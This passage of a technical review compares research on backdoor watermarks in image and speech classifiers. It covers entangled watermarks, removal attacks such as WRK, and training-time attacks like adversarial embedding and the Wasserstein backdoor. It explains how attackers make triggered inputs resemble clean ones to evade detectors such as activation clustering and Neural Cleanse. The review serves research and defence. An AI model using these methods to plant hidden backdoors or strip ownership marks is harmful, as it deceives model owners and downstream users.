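Fine-pruning, which adds retraining, reduced the copy's accuracy much less. In the most favourable setting, it brought watermark success down to around 20% before the copy's accuracy suffered. Most of the 40-point penalty therefore came from pruning without retraining. Jia and colleagues still count this as a success for the owner, because 20% is enough to prove theft.

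But the thief retrained on labels from the watermarked model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such labels carry information about the watermark even when the inputs are ordinary. They must, or extraction could not have copied the watermark. If the owner's model reported only its top class and was right about every input, its labels would match the true ones, and a copy trained on them would be no different from an honestly trained model. The information must therefore lie in the model's mistakes or in the probabilities it reports. Fine-pruning on those labels keeps training the watermark into the copy even though the goal is to remove it, so the result is little evidence about clean-data repair, where the labels don't come from the watermarked model.

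Another of their experiments comes close to the missing test. A thief might embed a second entangled watermark in the stolen copy and claim to be its owner. The real owner can respond by fine-pruning the copy on labels from the original model, which contains the owner's watermark but not the thief's. Pruning fewer than 10% of the neurons removed the thief's watermark and left the owner's, even though the same method had produced both. The comparison isn't perfect, since the thief's watermark went into a model that already had one, but it suggests that independent labels can remove an entangled watermark quite easily.

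Jia and colleagues reply that a thief with another source of labels could train their own model instead of stealing one. That is true of a thief with a full labelled dataset, but clean-data repair uses far less data than training a comparable model from scratch.

Lee and colleagues tested fine-tuning with partly independent data: half of a test set, which shared no images with the training set, and images from other datasets that the watermarked model labelled. On MNIST, 99.8% of the entangled watermark survived. Its success rate fell from 62.8% to 40.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.5% to 4.6% on CIFAR-10, and ended at 27.3% on German traffic signs. These figures don't measure how much accuracy the model lost as the watermark weakened.

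The images labelled by the watermarked model may have made the repair less effective. Lee and colleagues saw this effect with an unentangled watermark on traffic signs, using a stronger form of fine-tuning that also trains against imitation triggers. Watermark success stayed at 99.8% when they included those extra images, but fell to 0% with no loss of accuracy when they left them out. The watermark images and the extra images were both unrelated to traffic signs, so the effect may be smaller for other watermarks.

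Lukas and colleagues provide the best measurements of how much accuracy models lose when a watermark is removed. They tested eleven watermarks against a wide range of removal methods and counted a removal as successful only if the model lost no more than five points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they could remove every watermark, including the entangled one, with a loss of less than one point. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, removing the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by three points, compared with at most two for the others, so entanglement increased the loss by only about one point.

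The entangled watermark's survival also depended on how the thief made the copy. On both datasets, it survived when Lukas and colleagues trained a copy of the same design from scratch, but disappeared when they took a model already trained on other photographs and fine-tuned it on the outputs of the owner's model. They suggest that the watermark sits in low-level visual features, which the pretrained model had already learned from unmarked data. The watermark had persisted in Jia and colleagues' transfer test, but they started from a stolen copy that already had the watermarked features and retrained it for a different set of traffic signs. Retraining every layer only began to weaken those features.

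### Finding the watermark

Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small change that makes a model assign inputs to one class, did not detect the entangled watermark. On Fashion MNIST, the watermarked model's anomaly index averaged 1.24 over five runs, below the detection threshold of 2, while a model with a plain watermark scored 8.84. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the distances between classes. In their plots of the last hidden layer, the plain watermark moved the source and target classes closer, while the entangled one left the distance almost unchanged.

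Entanglement may not account for all of the low score. Jia and colleagues note that their watermark converts only one source class into one target class, which doesn't fit Neural Cleanse's assumption that a trigger works on every class. They also note that watermarked images can differ greatly from ordinary ones or come from another dataset. The single class pair can't explain the whole gap, however, because the plain watermark in their plots seems to use the same pair, and Neural Cleanse flagged that watermark easily. The result is reasonable evidence that entanglement helps to hide a watermark confined to one class pair, but it doesn't show that entanglement would hide a trigger that works on every class.

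They also looked for the trigger by altering blank images until the copy assigned them to the target class. The resulting images were less similar to the real watermarks (about 0.3) than random noise was (0.4).

Outlier detectors did far better. A thief who runs the copy as an online service could screen incoming queries and give random answers to suspicious ones. Jia and colleagues tried this on Fashion MNIST by applying two standard detectors to activations in the last hidden layer. Local Outlier Factor, which flags points in unusually sparse surroundings, caught 99.93% of watermarked inputs but lowered accuracy by 7.0 points because it also flagged ordinary images. Isolation Forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, caught 92.82% and lowered accuracy by 8.64 points.

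Jia and colleagues treat the lost accuracy as an advantage of the watermark. But the detection rates are hard to reconcile with thorough mixing. If watermarked inputs were indistinguishable from ordinary ones in that layer, the detector would have flagged both about equally often, perhaps one time in ten, judging by the accuracy lost. The evidence for mixing includes plots that compress the representation to two dimensions, and groups that overlap in such plots can be far apart in the full space. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has a backdoor also doesn't have to answer the flagged queries at random, and so wouldn't lose the seven points of accuracy.

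It is unclear whether entanglement made the watermark easier to detect in this way, since Jia and colleagues give no detection rate for plain watermarks. Frosst and colleagues had found that mixing the classes in hidden layers made it easier to recognise unfamiliar data, which had fewer neighbours than usual from the class the model predicted. That finding may not apply to watermarks, because the model has seen them in training.

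Entangled watermarks can also be detected without using the network's representations. Lee and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, on ordinary images, then flagged any image that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. On equal numbers of ordinary and entangled watermark images, where guessing would be 50% accurate, this method was 98.6% accurate on MNIST and 92.2% on traffic signs, but only 52.5% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result implies that at most about 3% of ordinary images were wrongly flagged, so screening can reduce accuracy by much less than seven points.

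### Disentangling with a guessed class pair

Jia and colleagues also test a thief who attacks the entanglement directly, an idea that later researchers developed into a dedicated removal method. This thief knows the trigger, or the outside dataset that supplied the watermark images, and every other setting except the source and target classes. The thief guesses the two classes, makes watermarked inputs for them, and trains the copy with the sign of κ reversed to pull the two groups apart.

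When the attacker guessed correctly, the watermark's success rate fell from 48.81% to 6.34% on Fashion MNIST and from 41.62% to 0.08% on MNIST. When the guess was wrong, it fell to 22.82% and 30.14% respectively, and the owner could still prove theft with about 30 queries. On Speech Commands, the success rate after the attack averaged 16.81%, with large variation, and the owner would have needed nearly 100 queries.

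Jia and colleagues argue that finding the right pair would be too expensive. Ten classes allow 90 ordered pairs, and training a copy for each would cost the thief more than the theft was worth. This assumes the thief has no cheaper way to find the pair. A thief who knew the trigger could add it to a few images from each class, send them to the owner's model, and see which class changed its label and to what. That would take a few queries per class and no training. The protection therefore comes from keeping the trigger secret, and Jia and colleagues themselves compare the watermark's settings to cryptographic keys.

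## A removal method built for entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues concluded that their entangled watermark withstands the methods used against backdoors. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested it against eight removal methods published between 2018 and 2023 and against the paper's own new method, the Watermark Removal attack (WRK). The paper assumes a thief who has copied a model by querying it, has the copy's weights and a small set of clean examples, and wants to remove the watermark before selling access to the copy.

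Xiao and colleagues tested removal on a stronger watermark than the original, so there was much more to remove. On CIFAR-10, the watermark success rate in their copies was 99.65%, about 82 points above the 17.53% rate for their unmarked model. In Jia and colleagues' own copies, it was only 18.74 points above the rate for an unmarked model.

### Scoring entanglement by its weakest layer

Xiao and colleagues also wanted a number for how entangled a watermark is. In each layer l, they average the representations of the watermarked inputs and, separately, those of ordinary inputs. They then compute the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The representation entanglement score is the lowest absolute value in any layer:

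$$\mathcal{RE} = \min_{l}\ \left|\frac{\bar h_w^{(l)}\cdot \bar h^{(l)}}{\|\bar h_w^{(l)}\|\ \|\bar h^{(l)}\|}\right|$$

They take the lowest value because they expect a single layer to be enough to stop a watermark from reaching a copy. Their proof covers a linear model, where a copy's answer to a new input is a weighted sum of the answers it was trained on. If the watermark's answers are at right angles to all of those, the copy can't reproduce them. In real networks, they plotted several watermarks and ordinary backdoors and found that success in the copy rose with the score. For the backdoors, success dropped sharply once the score was below 0.3.

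The score is a crude measure of overlap, though, and a high score is compatible with latent separability. For the earlier pair of neurons that output (1, 3) for clean inputs and (3, 1) for triggered ones, the cosine similarity is 0.6. That is twice the level at which transfer broke down, yet the two groups are easy to tell apart. The score also uses ordinary inputs from all classes, whereas the soft nearest neighbour loss mixes watermarked inputs with members of the target class.

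### What the kernel bound shows about removal

To connect the score to removal, Xiao and colleagues use neural tangent kernel theory, which approximates a network's response to small weight changes as linear. Write φ(x) here for the gradient of the model's output on x with respect to all its weights. A small training step on an ordinary input x changes the output on a watermarked input x_w in proportion to φ(x_w)·φ(x). For N_w watermarked and N ordinary inputs, their theorem states that

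$$\|\phi(X_w)\,\phi(X)^{\top}\|_2 \ \ge\ N_w N\cdot \mathcal{RE}.$$

The left side measures how strongly the two sets of gradients overlap. Earlier work had linked more overlap to greater resistance to removal, so Xiao and colleagues conclude that entanglement makes a watermark resilient.

Even if the bound holds, it shows only that training on ordinary inputs will affect an entangled watermark, not whether it will strengthen or erase it, because the norm is equally large whether the gradients point in the same direction or in opposite directions. The bound also doesn't cover training on altered inputs with wrong labels, which is how WRK works, and it doesn't estimate how much accuracy the model would lose if the watermark were removed.

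The proof also has gaps. It assumes that the contributions of different layers can't cancel, which is guaranteed only when the two inputs are identical. The constant is also too large. For a single linear layer with 100 watermarked and 100 ordinary inputs, all the same unit vector, the entanglement score is 1. The theorem then implies that the norm is at least 10,000, but it is actually 100. The evidence that entanglement protects a watermark therefore has to come from the experiments.

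### Removing a watermark without its trigger

Jia and colleagues' watermark gives marked images a new label, so a decision boundary must separate each original image from its marked version. WRK is designed to disrupt the regions beyond such boundaries without identifying which one contains the watermark.

In the step called boundary reshaping, the thief takes some of the clean images and changes each one strongly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The thief gives the altered images random labels and fine-tunes the copy on them together with the clean images. Adversarial training, an older technique, makes smaller changes and keeps the correct labels, so it moves the boundaries much less. The thief doesn't need to know the trigger, because the model's gradients give the direction of each change. The thief doesn't need to know the target class either, because with ten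 classes a random label differs from the target nine times out of ten.

The other step acts on the last layer. The thief resets its weights θ^L and adds a penalty for returning to the old ones, a technique taken from Min and colleagues' Feature Shift Tuning. The loss for fine-tuning is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WRK}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell\big(F(x),y\big) + \alpha\,\langle\theta^{L},\theta^{L}_{\mathrm{ini}}\rangle,$$

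where the average runs over the clean and altered images, and the second term grows as the new weights align with the old weights θ^L_ini. Again the thief needs no trigger, since the old weights are there in the copy. Whatever the last layer had learned about the watermark, it would have to learn again from data that contain no watermarked images.

This is a plausible way around the difficulty in the two-feature example, where training on clean data didn't push the feature extractor to change its representations of triggered inputs. The altered images put some pressure on the model to change its answers on inputs unlike the clean data. Resetting the last layer makes the error on clean images large again, so fine-tuning sends larger gradients back into the extractor. This mechanism is a guess, because Xiao and colleagues didn't measure how the representations of watermarked images moved during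 removal.

On CIFAR-10, using clean data amounting to 5% of the training set, WRK reduced the entangled watermark's success rate from 99.88% to 8.75%, while accuracy fell from 91.98% to 91.44%. Boundary reshaping alone reduced the success rate more than the last-layer step alone, to 12.30% compared with 23.55%.

The two steps contributed differently against other designs. Against MEA-Defender, another watermark built to survive extraction, boundary reshaping alone left a watermark success rate of 72.15%, while the last-layer step alone left 6.78%, slightly less than the full method's 7.64%. Against Blend, a backdoor that mixes a pattern into the image, each step alone left about half and the combination left 9.80%. WRK took the entangled watermark below the rate in unmarked models, but not MEA-Defender's or Blend's, for which the unmarked rates are 0.96% and 1.53%. This contradicts Xiao and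 colleagues' statement that it did so for every watermark.

### Did the eight earlier methods fail?

Xiao and colleagues argue that earlier tests gave a false sense of security because existing removal methods fail against entangled watermarks. Their results support this only in part. The table shows the success rate of Jia and colleagues' watermark after each method, in per cent, with accuracy in brackets. ImageNette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes, for which the thief had 10% of the data. Unmarked models score 17.5% on the CIFAR-10 watermark and 14.3% on the ImageNette one.

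| Removal method | CIFAR-10, owner's model | CIFAR-10, stolen copy | ImageNette, owner's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 (92.0) | 99.7 (89.2) | 100.0 (86.4) |
| Neural Cleanse | no class flagged | 96.7 (89.0) | 99.6 (84.8) |
| I-BAU (trigger inversion) | 100.0 (90.4) | 99.2 (88.4) | 99.1 (86.3) |
| BTI-DBF (trigger inversion) | 12.7 (90.2) | 10.2 (87.1) | 92.6 (85.9) |
| CLP (pruning) | 95.6 (90.2) | 100.0 (68.3) | 98.8 (85.9) |
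| Fine-pruning | 100.0 (89.9) | 81.7 (87.8) | 98.7 (84.5) |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 100.0 (91.8) | 99.6 (87.5) | 98.6 (84.4) |
| SEAM (fine-tuning) | 22.9 (90.5) | 10.2 (88.6) | 99.2 (83.3) |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 23.6 (90.0) | 5.3 (87.3) | 69.1 (84.0) |
| WRK | 8.8 (91.4) | 5.9 (88.5) | 10.6 (84.4) |

On the owner's CIFAR-10 model, BTI-DBF reduced the watermark's success rate below that of an unmarked model, so the watermark no longer gave the owner evidence of ownership. SEAM and Feature Shift Tuning left it five or six points above the unmarked rate. All three lost more accuracy than WRK, between 1.5 and 2 points. The SEAM result is less certain than the others because individual runs differed from its average by up to 13 points. Its averages, 90.49% accuracy and 22.89% success, also appear in the ablation as the result of adversarial training, so one of the entries may be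 a copying error.

The stolen copy is the more relevant case because it is the model the thief has. On that copy, BTI-DBF, SEAM and Feature Shift Tuning all brought the watermark well below 17.5%. Feature Shift Tuning left slightly less of the watermark than WRK did, and SEAM lost slightly less accuracy than WRK (0.58 points against 0.64). Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of related work that BTI-DBF and Feature Shift Tuning can remove strongly entangled watermarks, which contradicts the broader claim in their introduction.

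The claim holds on ImageNette. The eight other methods all left at least 69% success there, and only WRK removed the watermark, lowering accuracy by 2.07 points. That loss may not come from disentangling, since removing Blend on ImageNette lowered accuracy by almost as much (2.03 points) and removing MEA-Defender lowered it by only 0.30. Xiao and colleagues don't report a WRK run on an unmarked model, so we can't tell how much of the 2.07 points comes from the method itself.

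Pruning, fine-pruning and distillation were among the methods that failed everywhere, so entanglement did defeat many standard defenses. BTI-DBF's success on CIFAR-10 is more surprising, because trigger inversion was expected to struggle with this watermark. Neural Cleanse indeed flagged no class in the owner's CIFAR-10 model, which matches Jia and colleagues' result on Fashion MNIST. It did flag something in the copy and on ImageNette, but the repair that followed barely weakened the watermark.

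WRK also depends on its settings more than the headline result suggests. Xiao and colleagues tried three strengths for each step. With the weakest perturbation, between 31% and 91% of the entangled watermark survived. A thief can measure accuracy but not watermark success, and the most accurate of the nine resulting models (91.82%) kept 91% of the watermark. A cautious thief could choose the strongest perturbation, which always left 4% or less of the watermark but lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.8 points. The 0.54-point loss is possible with well-chosen settings, but a thief who doesn't know the watermark may lose several times as much accuracy.

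### A watermark built from a whole class

Xiao and colleagues attribute the weakness that WRK exploits to how owners make watermarks. If every watermarked image is an altered ordinary image with a new label, a boundary will always separate the two versions. In their alternative, Class-Feature Watermarks, the owner collects unaltered images from several classes outside the model's task and trains the model to give them all one label. For CIFAR-10, they used 150 images from ten unrelated classes. An unmarked model scatters such images over many labels, so a model that groups them together is probably a copy.

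This design is a backdoor only in a loose sense. The unrelated images trigger hidden behaviour, but nobody can get the target label by adding a pattern to an ordinary input. An attacker who wants a sticker that makes the model classify any stop sign as a speed-limit sign couldn't use it, so the design's resilience is weak evidence of how long a malicious backdoor would last.

After the usual training, the owner fine-tunes the model with two extra terms. One raises the cosine similarity between the average representations of the watermark images and the ordinary images, layer by layer, which directly increases the entanglement score. The other keeps the watermark images close together. Its formula is

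$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CD}^2} = \frac{1}{N_w^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|\big(h_j-h_i\big)V\big|,$$

where h_i is the representation of watermark image i just before the last layer, and the columns of V are the main directions in which ordinary representations vary.

The second term follows from the same linear approximation as the bound. If extraction or fine-tuning changes the weights by Δθ, the difference between the outputs for two watermark images changes by (φ(x_j) − φ(x_i))·Δθ. The thief trains mostly on ordinary data, so Δθ lies mainly along the directions that matter for ordinary inputs. If φ(x_i) and φ(x_j) agree along those directions, the two outputs will change by similar amounts, even if they move away from their original label. Xiao and colleagues found that the main directions of ordinary representations stay similar after extraction and after most removal methods, but not after I-BAU.

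Because the group may move as a whole, they also changed the ownership test. They now count images that receive either the watermark label or a "deformation label", the class into which removal tends to push the group. They predict the deformation label from the model's geometry, choosing the class whose main direction of variation is most opposed to that of the watermark label's class. On CIFAR-10, an unmarked model scores 12% on the combined measure.

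After WRK, the owner's models scored at least 94.9% on this measure across three image tasks, one text task and one audio task. The copies scored between 64.7% and 88.7%. The abstract gives 70.15% as the minimum for copies, but the paper's results include 64.7% for CIFAR-20, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes. If we count only the original label, the copies scored between 56% and 73%. The watermark lowered the owner's model's accuracy by at most 0.4 points on four tasks and 2.7 points on ImageNette.

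### Entanglement or compactness

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 of training with each extra term separately to see what it contributes. The spread is the average squared distance, in hundreds, of the watermark images from their centre in a two-dimensional plot of the copy's representations.

| Extra training | Entanglement score | Owner's accuracy | Copy: watermark label | Copy: either label | Copy: spread |
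|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 93.70 | 57.33 | 70.00 | 10.30 |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 0.85 | 90.13 | 73.33 | 77.33 | 11.12 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 93.31 | 92.00 | 94.00 | 8.17 |
| Compactness | 0.04 | 93.40 | 68.67 | 84.00 | 2.47 |
| Cosine similarity and compactness | 0.75 | 93.26 | 91.33 | 94.00 | 2.74 |

The watermark survives extraction because of entanglement. Raising the entanglement score from 0.19 to 0.92 increased watermark success in the copy from 57% to 92%, and adding compactness brought no further gain. The cosine term reached 94% on the combined measure without compactness, although Xiao and colleagues credit compactness with the rise from 70% to 94%.

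The score doesn't fully explain survival. With compactness alone it fell to 0.04, meaning the average representations were nearly at right angles in at least one layer. The copy should therefore have lost the watermark, but it kept 69%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this kind of survival to the watermark images being real photographs, which presumably share visual features with the thief's queries. The soft nearest neighbour loss also produced a high score, 0.85, but much less survival than the cosine term, and it lowered the owner's accuracy by more than three points.

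Compactness matters more after removal. When Xiao and colleagues trained a class-feature watermark only for compactness and then applied WRK, the share of images given the watermark label fell from 100% to 19.60%. The images' representations still formed a tight group in a plot, so the owner could recognise what remained of the watermark. When the watermark was trained with both terms, the model still gave the watermark label to 94.72% of the images after the same attack.

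The description of that experiment mentions only the compactness term. If training did leave out the cosine term, entanglement accounts for much of the gap between 19.60% and 94.72%, although the comparison is loose because the two models used different numbers of watermark images. Entanglement is not enough without the class-level design, because WRK removed Jia and colleagues' strongly entangled watermark. Most likely, the class-feature watermark keeps its label because it is entangled and has no altered source images for WRK to exploit, while compactness helps the owner recognise the watermark if the label changes.

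WRK was not designed for this watermark either. On stolen CIFAR-10 copies, Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF each reduced the combined measure to 72.67%, compared with 79.33% for WRK, so the attack that worked best on older watermarks was not the most damaging here. Xiao and colleagues didn't try an attack that targets groups of unrelated images, for example by training the copy to scatter them. The watermark is therefore untested against a thief who knows how it works, the same gap they found in the evaluation of its predecessors.

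Such a thief might also look for the group. Xiao and colleagues applied Local Outlier Factor and Isolation Forest to the last hidden layer, as Jia and colleagues had, but looked for points in unusually dense regions instead of sparse ones. The better result was an AUC of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. That is far weaker than the 99.93% detection rate for entangled watermarks on Fashion MNIST, although the two figures measure different things. Both detectors score points individually, so a method that searches for tight groups could do better.

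### Other tests of watermark removal

Earlier evaluations had already given owners less reason for confidence than Xiao and colleagues imply. Lukas and colleagues removed the entangled watermark in 2021, with small losses on small images and somewhat larger losses on large ones. WRK's losses of 0.54 and 2.07 points follow the same pattern. Lukas and colleagues also found that no single published attack removed all eleven of their watermarks, but combinations of attacks did. WRK also combines two steps, which compensate for each other's weaknesses in much the same way.

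The threshold for removal depends on the watermark. *Neural Dehydration* (2023), which develops a removal method for thieves with little data, uses 20 unmarked models to set the success rate needed to prove ownership. For a watermark made by adding noise to images, that rate is 47% on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% on CIFAR-100, so a watermark with 40% success left would prove ownership only on CIFAR-100. By this standard, the 23% that SEAM and Feature Shift Tuning left on Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model is close to complete removal, since an unmarked model scores 17.5%.

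A low success rate immediately after removal may also be temporary. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025, *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*) weakened backdoor watermarks by fine-tuning, then retrained the models on the original clean training data without any watermarked inputs. Watermark success recovered, in some cases to 100%, if fine-tuning hadn't moved the weights too far. An owner could use this to prove theft if the suspect service let customers fine-tune its model or an impartial third party did the retraining. Xiao and colleagues didn't retrain their repaired models this way, so WRK may have suppressed some watermarks without erasing them. Its last-layer reset and randomly labelled images might move the weights far enough to prevent recovery, but that needs testing.

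A thief may not need a separate removal step. In *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, Luan, Tan and colleagues choose the extraction queries so that the copy never learns the watermark. They map candidate queries into the feature space of a network trained without labels, pick a small set that covers this space evenly, and treat watermark patterns as outliers. They report that this removes watermarks across several datasets with far fewer queries than earlier extraction methods. Leaving out watermarked images may help less against an entangled watermark, which Jia and colleagues designed to reach the copy through the owner's answers to ordinary inputs. Fewer queries would give the thief fewer of those answers, but also less information for copying the normal task.

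## Attacks that make triggered inputs resemble clean ones inside the network

Jia and colleagues added a term to the training loss so that their watermark would survive copying. Attackers who control training have added similar terms, usually to hide a backdoor from a defender who inspects the network's representations. The papers on these attacks test detection at length but repair with clean data only briefly, if at all. A backdoor's success against a detector is little evidence of how it would fare under repair.

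### Detectors that expect two clusters

Two defences from 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, use latent separability to clean a suspect training set. The defender trains a model on the data and collects its representations of all examples with the same label. For the target class, these examples include genuine members and poisoned ones.

Activation clustering compresses each representation to between 10 and 15 numbers and splits the examples into two clusters. To check whether a cluster is poisoned, the defender trains a new model without it and then has that model label the excluded examples. The new model tends to assign mislabelled examples to their true classes.

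The spectral signatures defense finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples are poisoned, and their average representation differs from the clean average by a vector Δ. If both groups have the same spread, the poisoning adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² in the direction of Δ. Suppose also that the clean examples have a variance of at most 4 in any direction. With ε = 0.1 and ‖Δ‖ = 10, the poisoning adds 9, which stands out. With ‖Δ‖ = 2, it adds only 0.36, and the direction the defender finds will probably have nothing to do with the trigger.

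The two groups may still be easy to tell apart. If the clean examples have a standard deviation of 0.2 along Δ, a gap of 2 is ten standard deviations wide. An attacker can therefore defeat this detector while leaving the clusters completely separate. SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement, estimates the normal variation in each direction and rescales by it before looking for outliers, so it should catch this gap.

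### Four measures of distance

Write T(x) for an input with the trigger added and φ for the representation at some hidden layer. An attacker who controls training can minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\ell\big(f(T(x)),\,y_t\big)\;+\;\lambda\,D\big(\varphi(T(x)),\ \text{clean representations}\big).$$

The first term keeps clean accuracy high, the second trains the network to classify triggered inputs as the target class $y_t$, and the third penalises the distance $D$ between triggered and clean representations. Four well-known attacks differ mainly in their choice of $D$.

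| Attack | What triggered inputs should match | Measure of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Latent backdoor (2019) | the target class's average representation | mean squared error |
| Adversarial embedding (2019) | clean inputs as a group | how well a second network tells the groups apart |
| Wasserstein backdoor (2021) | clean inputs as a group | how far one group must move to become the other |
| DEFEAT (2022) | the same image without the trigger | difference in the outputs of small added classifiers |

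In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed the latent backdoor for transfer learning, where a customer downloads a large "teacher" model, freezes most of its layers and retrains the rest for a new task. The attacker targets a class the teacher doesn't have yet, such as a person the customer will later add to a face recogniser. Because the released teacher has no label for that person, the attacker leaves out the second term and relies on the distance. Training moves triggered inputs, at one chosen layer, to where the target person's photographs land. When the customer adds the person as a class, retraining attaches the label to that place and the backdoor starts to work.

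Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, train a second network, the discriminator, instead of choosing a formula for the distance. The discriminator learns to guess from a representation whether the input had a trigger, and they train the classifier to make it guess badly. They reason that any detector that works on representations needs some difference between triggered and clean inputs, so the attacker should remove every difference that a network can learn.

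A discriminator gives poor guidance when clean and triggered inputs are far apart. If clean inputs score 1, 2 and 3 on some feature, a good discriminator separates them perfectly from triggered inputs whether those score 11, 12 and 13 or 101, 102 and 103. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) uses the Wasserstein distance partly for this reason. In one dimension, this distance is found by sorting both groups and measuring the gaps between matching members, which gives 10 and 100 for these two cases. Representations have many dimensions, so the method projects them onto several directions, computes the distance along each and combines the results. In the paper's formula, the penalty acts on the network that generates the triggers, while the classifier trains only on the labels.

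DEFEAT (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attaches small classifiers to several hidden layers, trains them on clean data and then freezes them. It penalizes differences between their outputs for an image with the trigger and for the same image without it. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, Qian and Zhang, 2022) also forces triggered representations to be "entangled" with clean ones, using a trigger that changes less than 1% of an image's pixels.

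None of these attacks can reduce every such distance to zero and still work. In Tan and Shokri's formula, the clean group contains inputs from all classes. If triggered inputs had exactly the same distribution as that group inside the network, the later layers would give them the same mix of labels, so with ten equally common classes only about 10% would get the target label. An attack can still make triggered inputs exactly match clean inputs from the target class, as the latent backdoor is designed to do.

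DEFEAT's penalty works in the opposite direction. It favours triggered photographs of dogs that the added classifiers still label as dogs, while the network's actual output must change to the target class. The backdoor must therefore rely on some feature that the added classifiers don't use. This may hide the trigger from certain detectors, but it doesn't make triggered images share features with the target class. They could even form a distinct cluster within that class, though this is a guess because Zhao and colleagues did not test a clustering defence.

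### How well the representations hide the trigger

Tan and Shokri tested two network designs on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. With an ordinary backdoor, the spectral signatures defense missed at most 2.4% of the poisoned examples, and attack success after retraining on the cleaned data was 1.5% or less. With adversarial embedding, it missed between 47% and 69% of them, and attack success after retraining was 90% to 97%. Activation clustering did about as badly, with attack success of 74% to 96% after retraining, even though they assumed that the defender always picked the right cluster to remove.

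These results depend on an odd setup in which the defender has the whole training set, cleans it with the attacker's model, and then retrains a model from scratch. That defender could also train their own screening model. Trained on the same poisoned data without the attacker's penalty, it would have the ordinary backdoor that both detectors caught. Adversarial embedding makes more sense against a defender who receives only the finished model and screens inputs as they arrive, but the retraining experiments don't measure that.

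Doan and colleagues report that their Wasserstein backdoor mixes triggered and clean inputs more thoroughly than the older attacks. They measure this with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two clusters exactly match the division into clean and triggered inputs and about 0 when the match is no better than chance. Across the same four combinations of network and dataset, the index was between 0.98 and 1.00 for BadNets, between 0.0006 and 0.64 for adversarial embedding, and between 0.0002 and 0.10 for the Wasserstein backdoor. The figures for the two older attacks are identical to Tan and Shokri's, so the comparison seems to combine results from two papers rather than come from a single experiment.

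The Wasserstein backdoor's penalty removed most of the difference between clean and triggered inputs inside the network, but not all of it. On CIFAR-10, Doan and colleagues measured a distance of 0.084 between clean and triggered inputs with a single target class, and 0.125 when each class had its own target. Two random sets of clean inputs were 0.027 apart. Another attack by the same group, which did not use the penalty, scored 0.261 and 0.463. Qi and colleagues later cited the Wasserstein backdoor as one example of attackers who control training making clean and triggered inputs completely indistinguishable, which is stronger than these measurements support.

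Triggered and clean inputs may still differ more inside the network than these numbers suggest. For efficiency, Doan and colleagues project the representations onto one direction per class, taken from the weights of the last layer, which gives 10 directions for CIFAR-10, where a representation has 512 numbers. They offer a proof that the result is a true distance, meaning that it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The proof wrongly treats the projection of a representation onto a single number as reversible. Two groups can agree along all 10 directions and differ along the other 502. The near-zero Rand indices suggest that ordinary clustering doesn't detect such a difference, but a detector built to look for it might.

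The papers also treat evading Neural Cleanse and STRIP as evidence of stealth. STRIP overlays an input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, since a strong trigger tends to determine the prediction even after mixing. For both the Wasserstein backdoor and DEFEAT, STRIP produced similar scores for clean and triggered images, and Neural Cleanse found no anomaly above its threshold of 2.

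Doan and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly and has no latent penalty. Neural Cleanse missed it too, even though WaNet's triggered inputs sit far from clean ones in the representation, at a distance of 0.253. So the latent penalty is probably not why Neural Cleanse fails. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch, whereas warping and faint noise change the whole image.

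Yao and colleagues' result is harder to interpret. On a customer's model with the latent backdoor, Neural Cleanse produced a trigger that looked quite different from the real one. They suspect that a search running from pixels to labels can't find a manipulation that ends at a middle layer. But Neural Cleanse raises an alarm if it finds an unusually small trigger, even one that differs from the real trigger, and they give no anomaly score for the target class.

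### Pruning and retraining the attacked models

Retraining the layers that carry the latent backdoor removed it. In the face recogniser, Yao and colleagues planted it at the 14th of 16 layers. Attack success was 100% when the customer froze the first 14 or 15 layers, as the attacker recommends, but fell to 0% when the customer also retrained any layer before the 14th. The customer's data contained no triggers, so retraining on clean data was enough to remove a backdoor whose triggered inputs closely matched the target class.

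The two-feature example predicts this result, and it matches what Min and colleagues found when they retrained the extractor of their image classifiers.

Accuracy fell as the customer retrained more layers. Yao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a customer who relies on transfer learning rarely has enough data to train a whole network. Accuracy would presumably also fall with a clean teacher, and they show no comparison with one, so the drop isn't evidence that the backdoor and the face task were inseparable. The attack itself had already lowered accuracy on the face task, where the customer's model reached 91.8% with the infected teacher and 97.4% with a clean one. The three other tasks showed no such loss.

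Fine-pruning did worse than retraining the early layers. Attack success began to fall once a quarter of the neurons had been pruned, but Yao and colleagues write that clean accuracy ended below 11.5%. Their caption could also mean that accuracy dropped by 11 points. Blurring the input images was no more practical, because accuracy had fallen below 65% by the time attack success was under 20%.

Tan and Shokri tested pruning without retraining, using Wang and colleagues' method of deleting the neurons whose average activation changes most when the trigger is present. They gave the defender the true trigger. Against adversarial embedding on CIFAR-10, pruning did not completely remove the backdoor until accuracy had dropped to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

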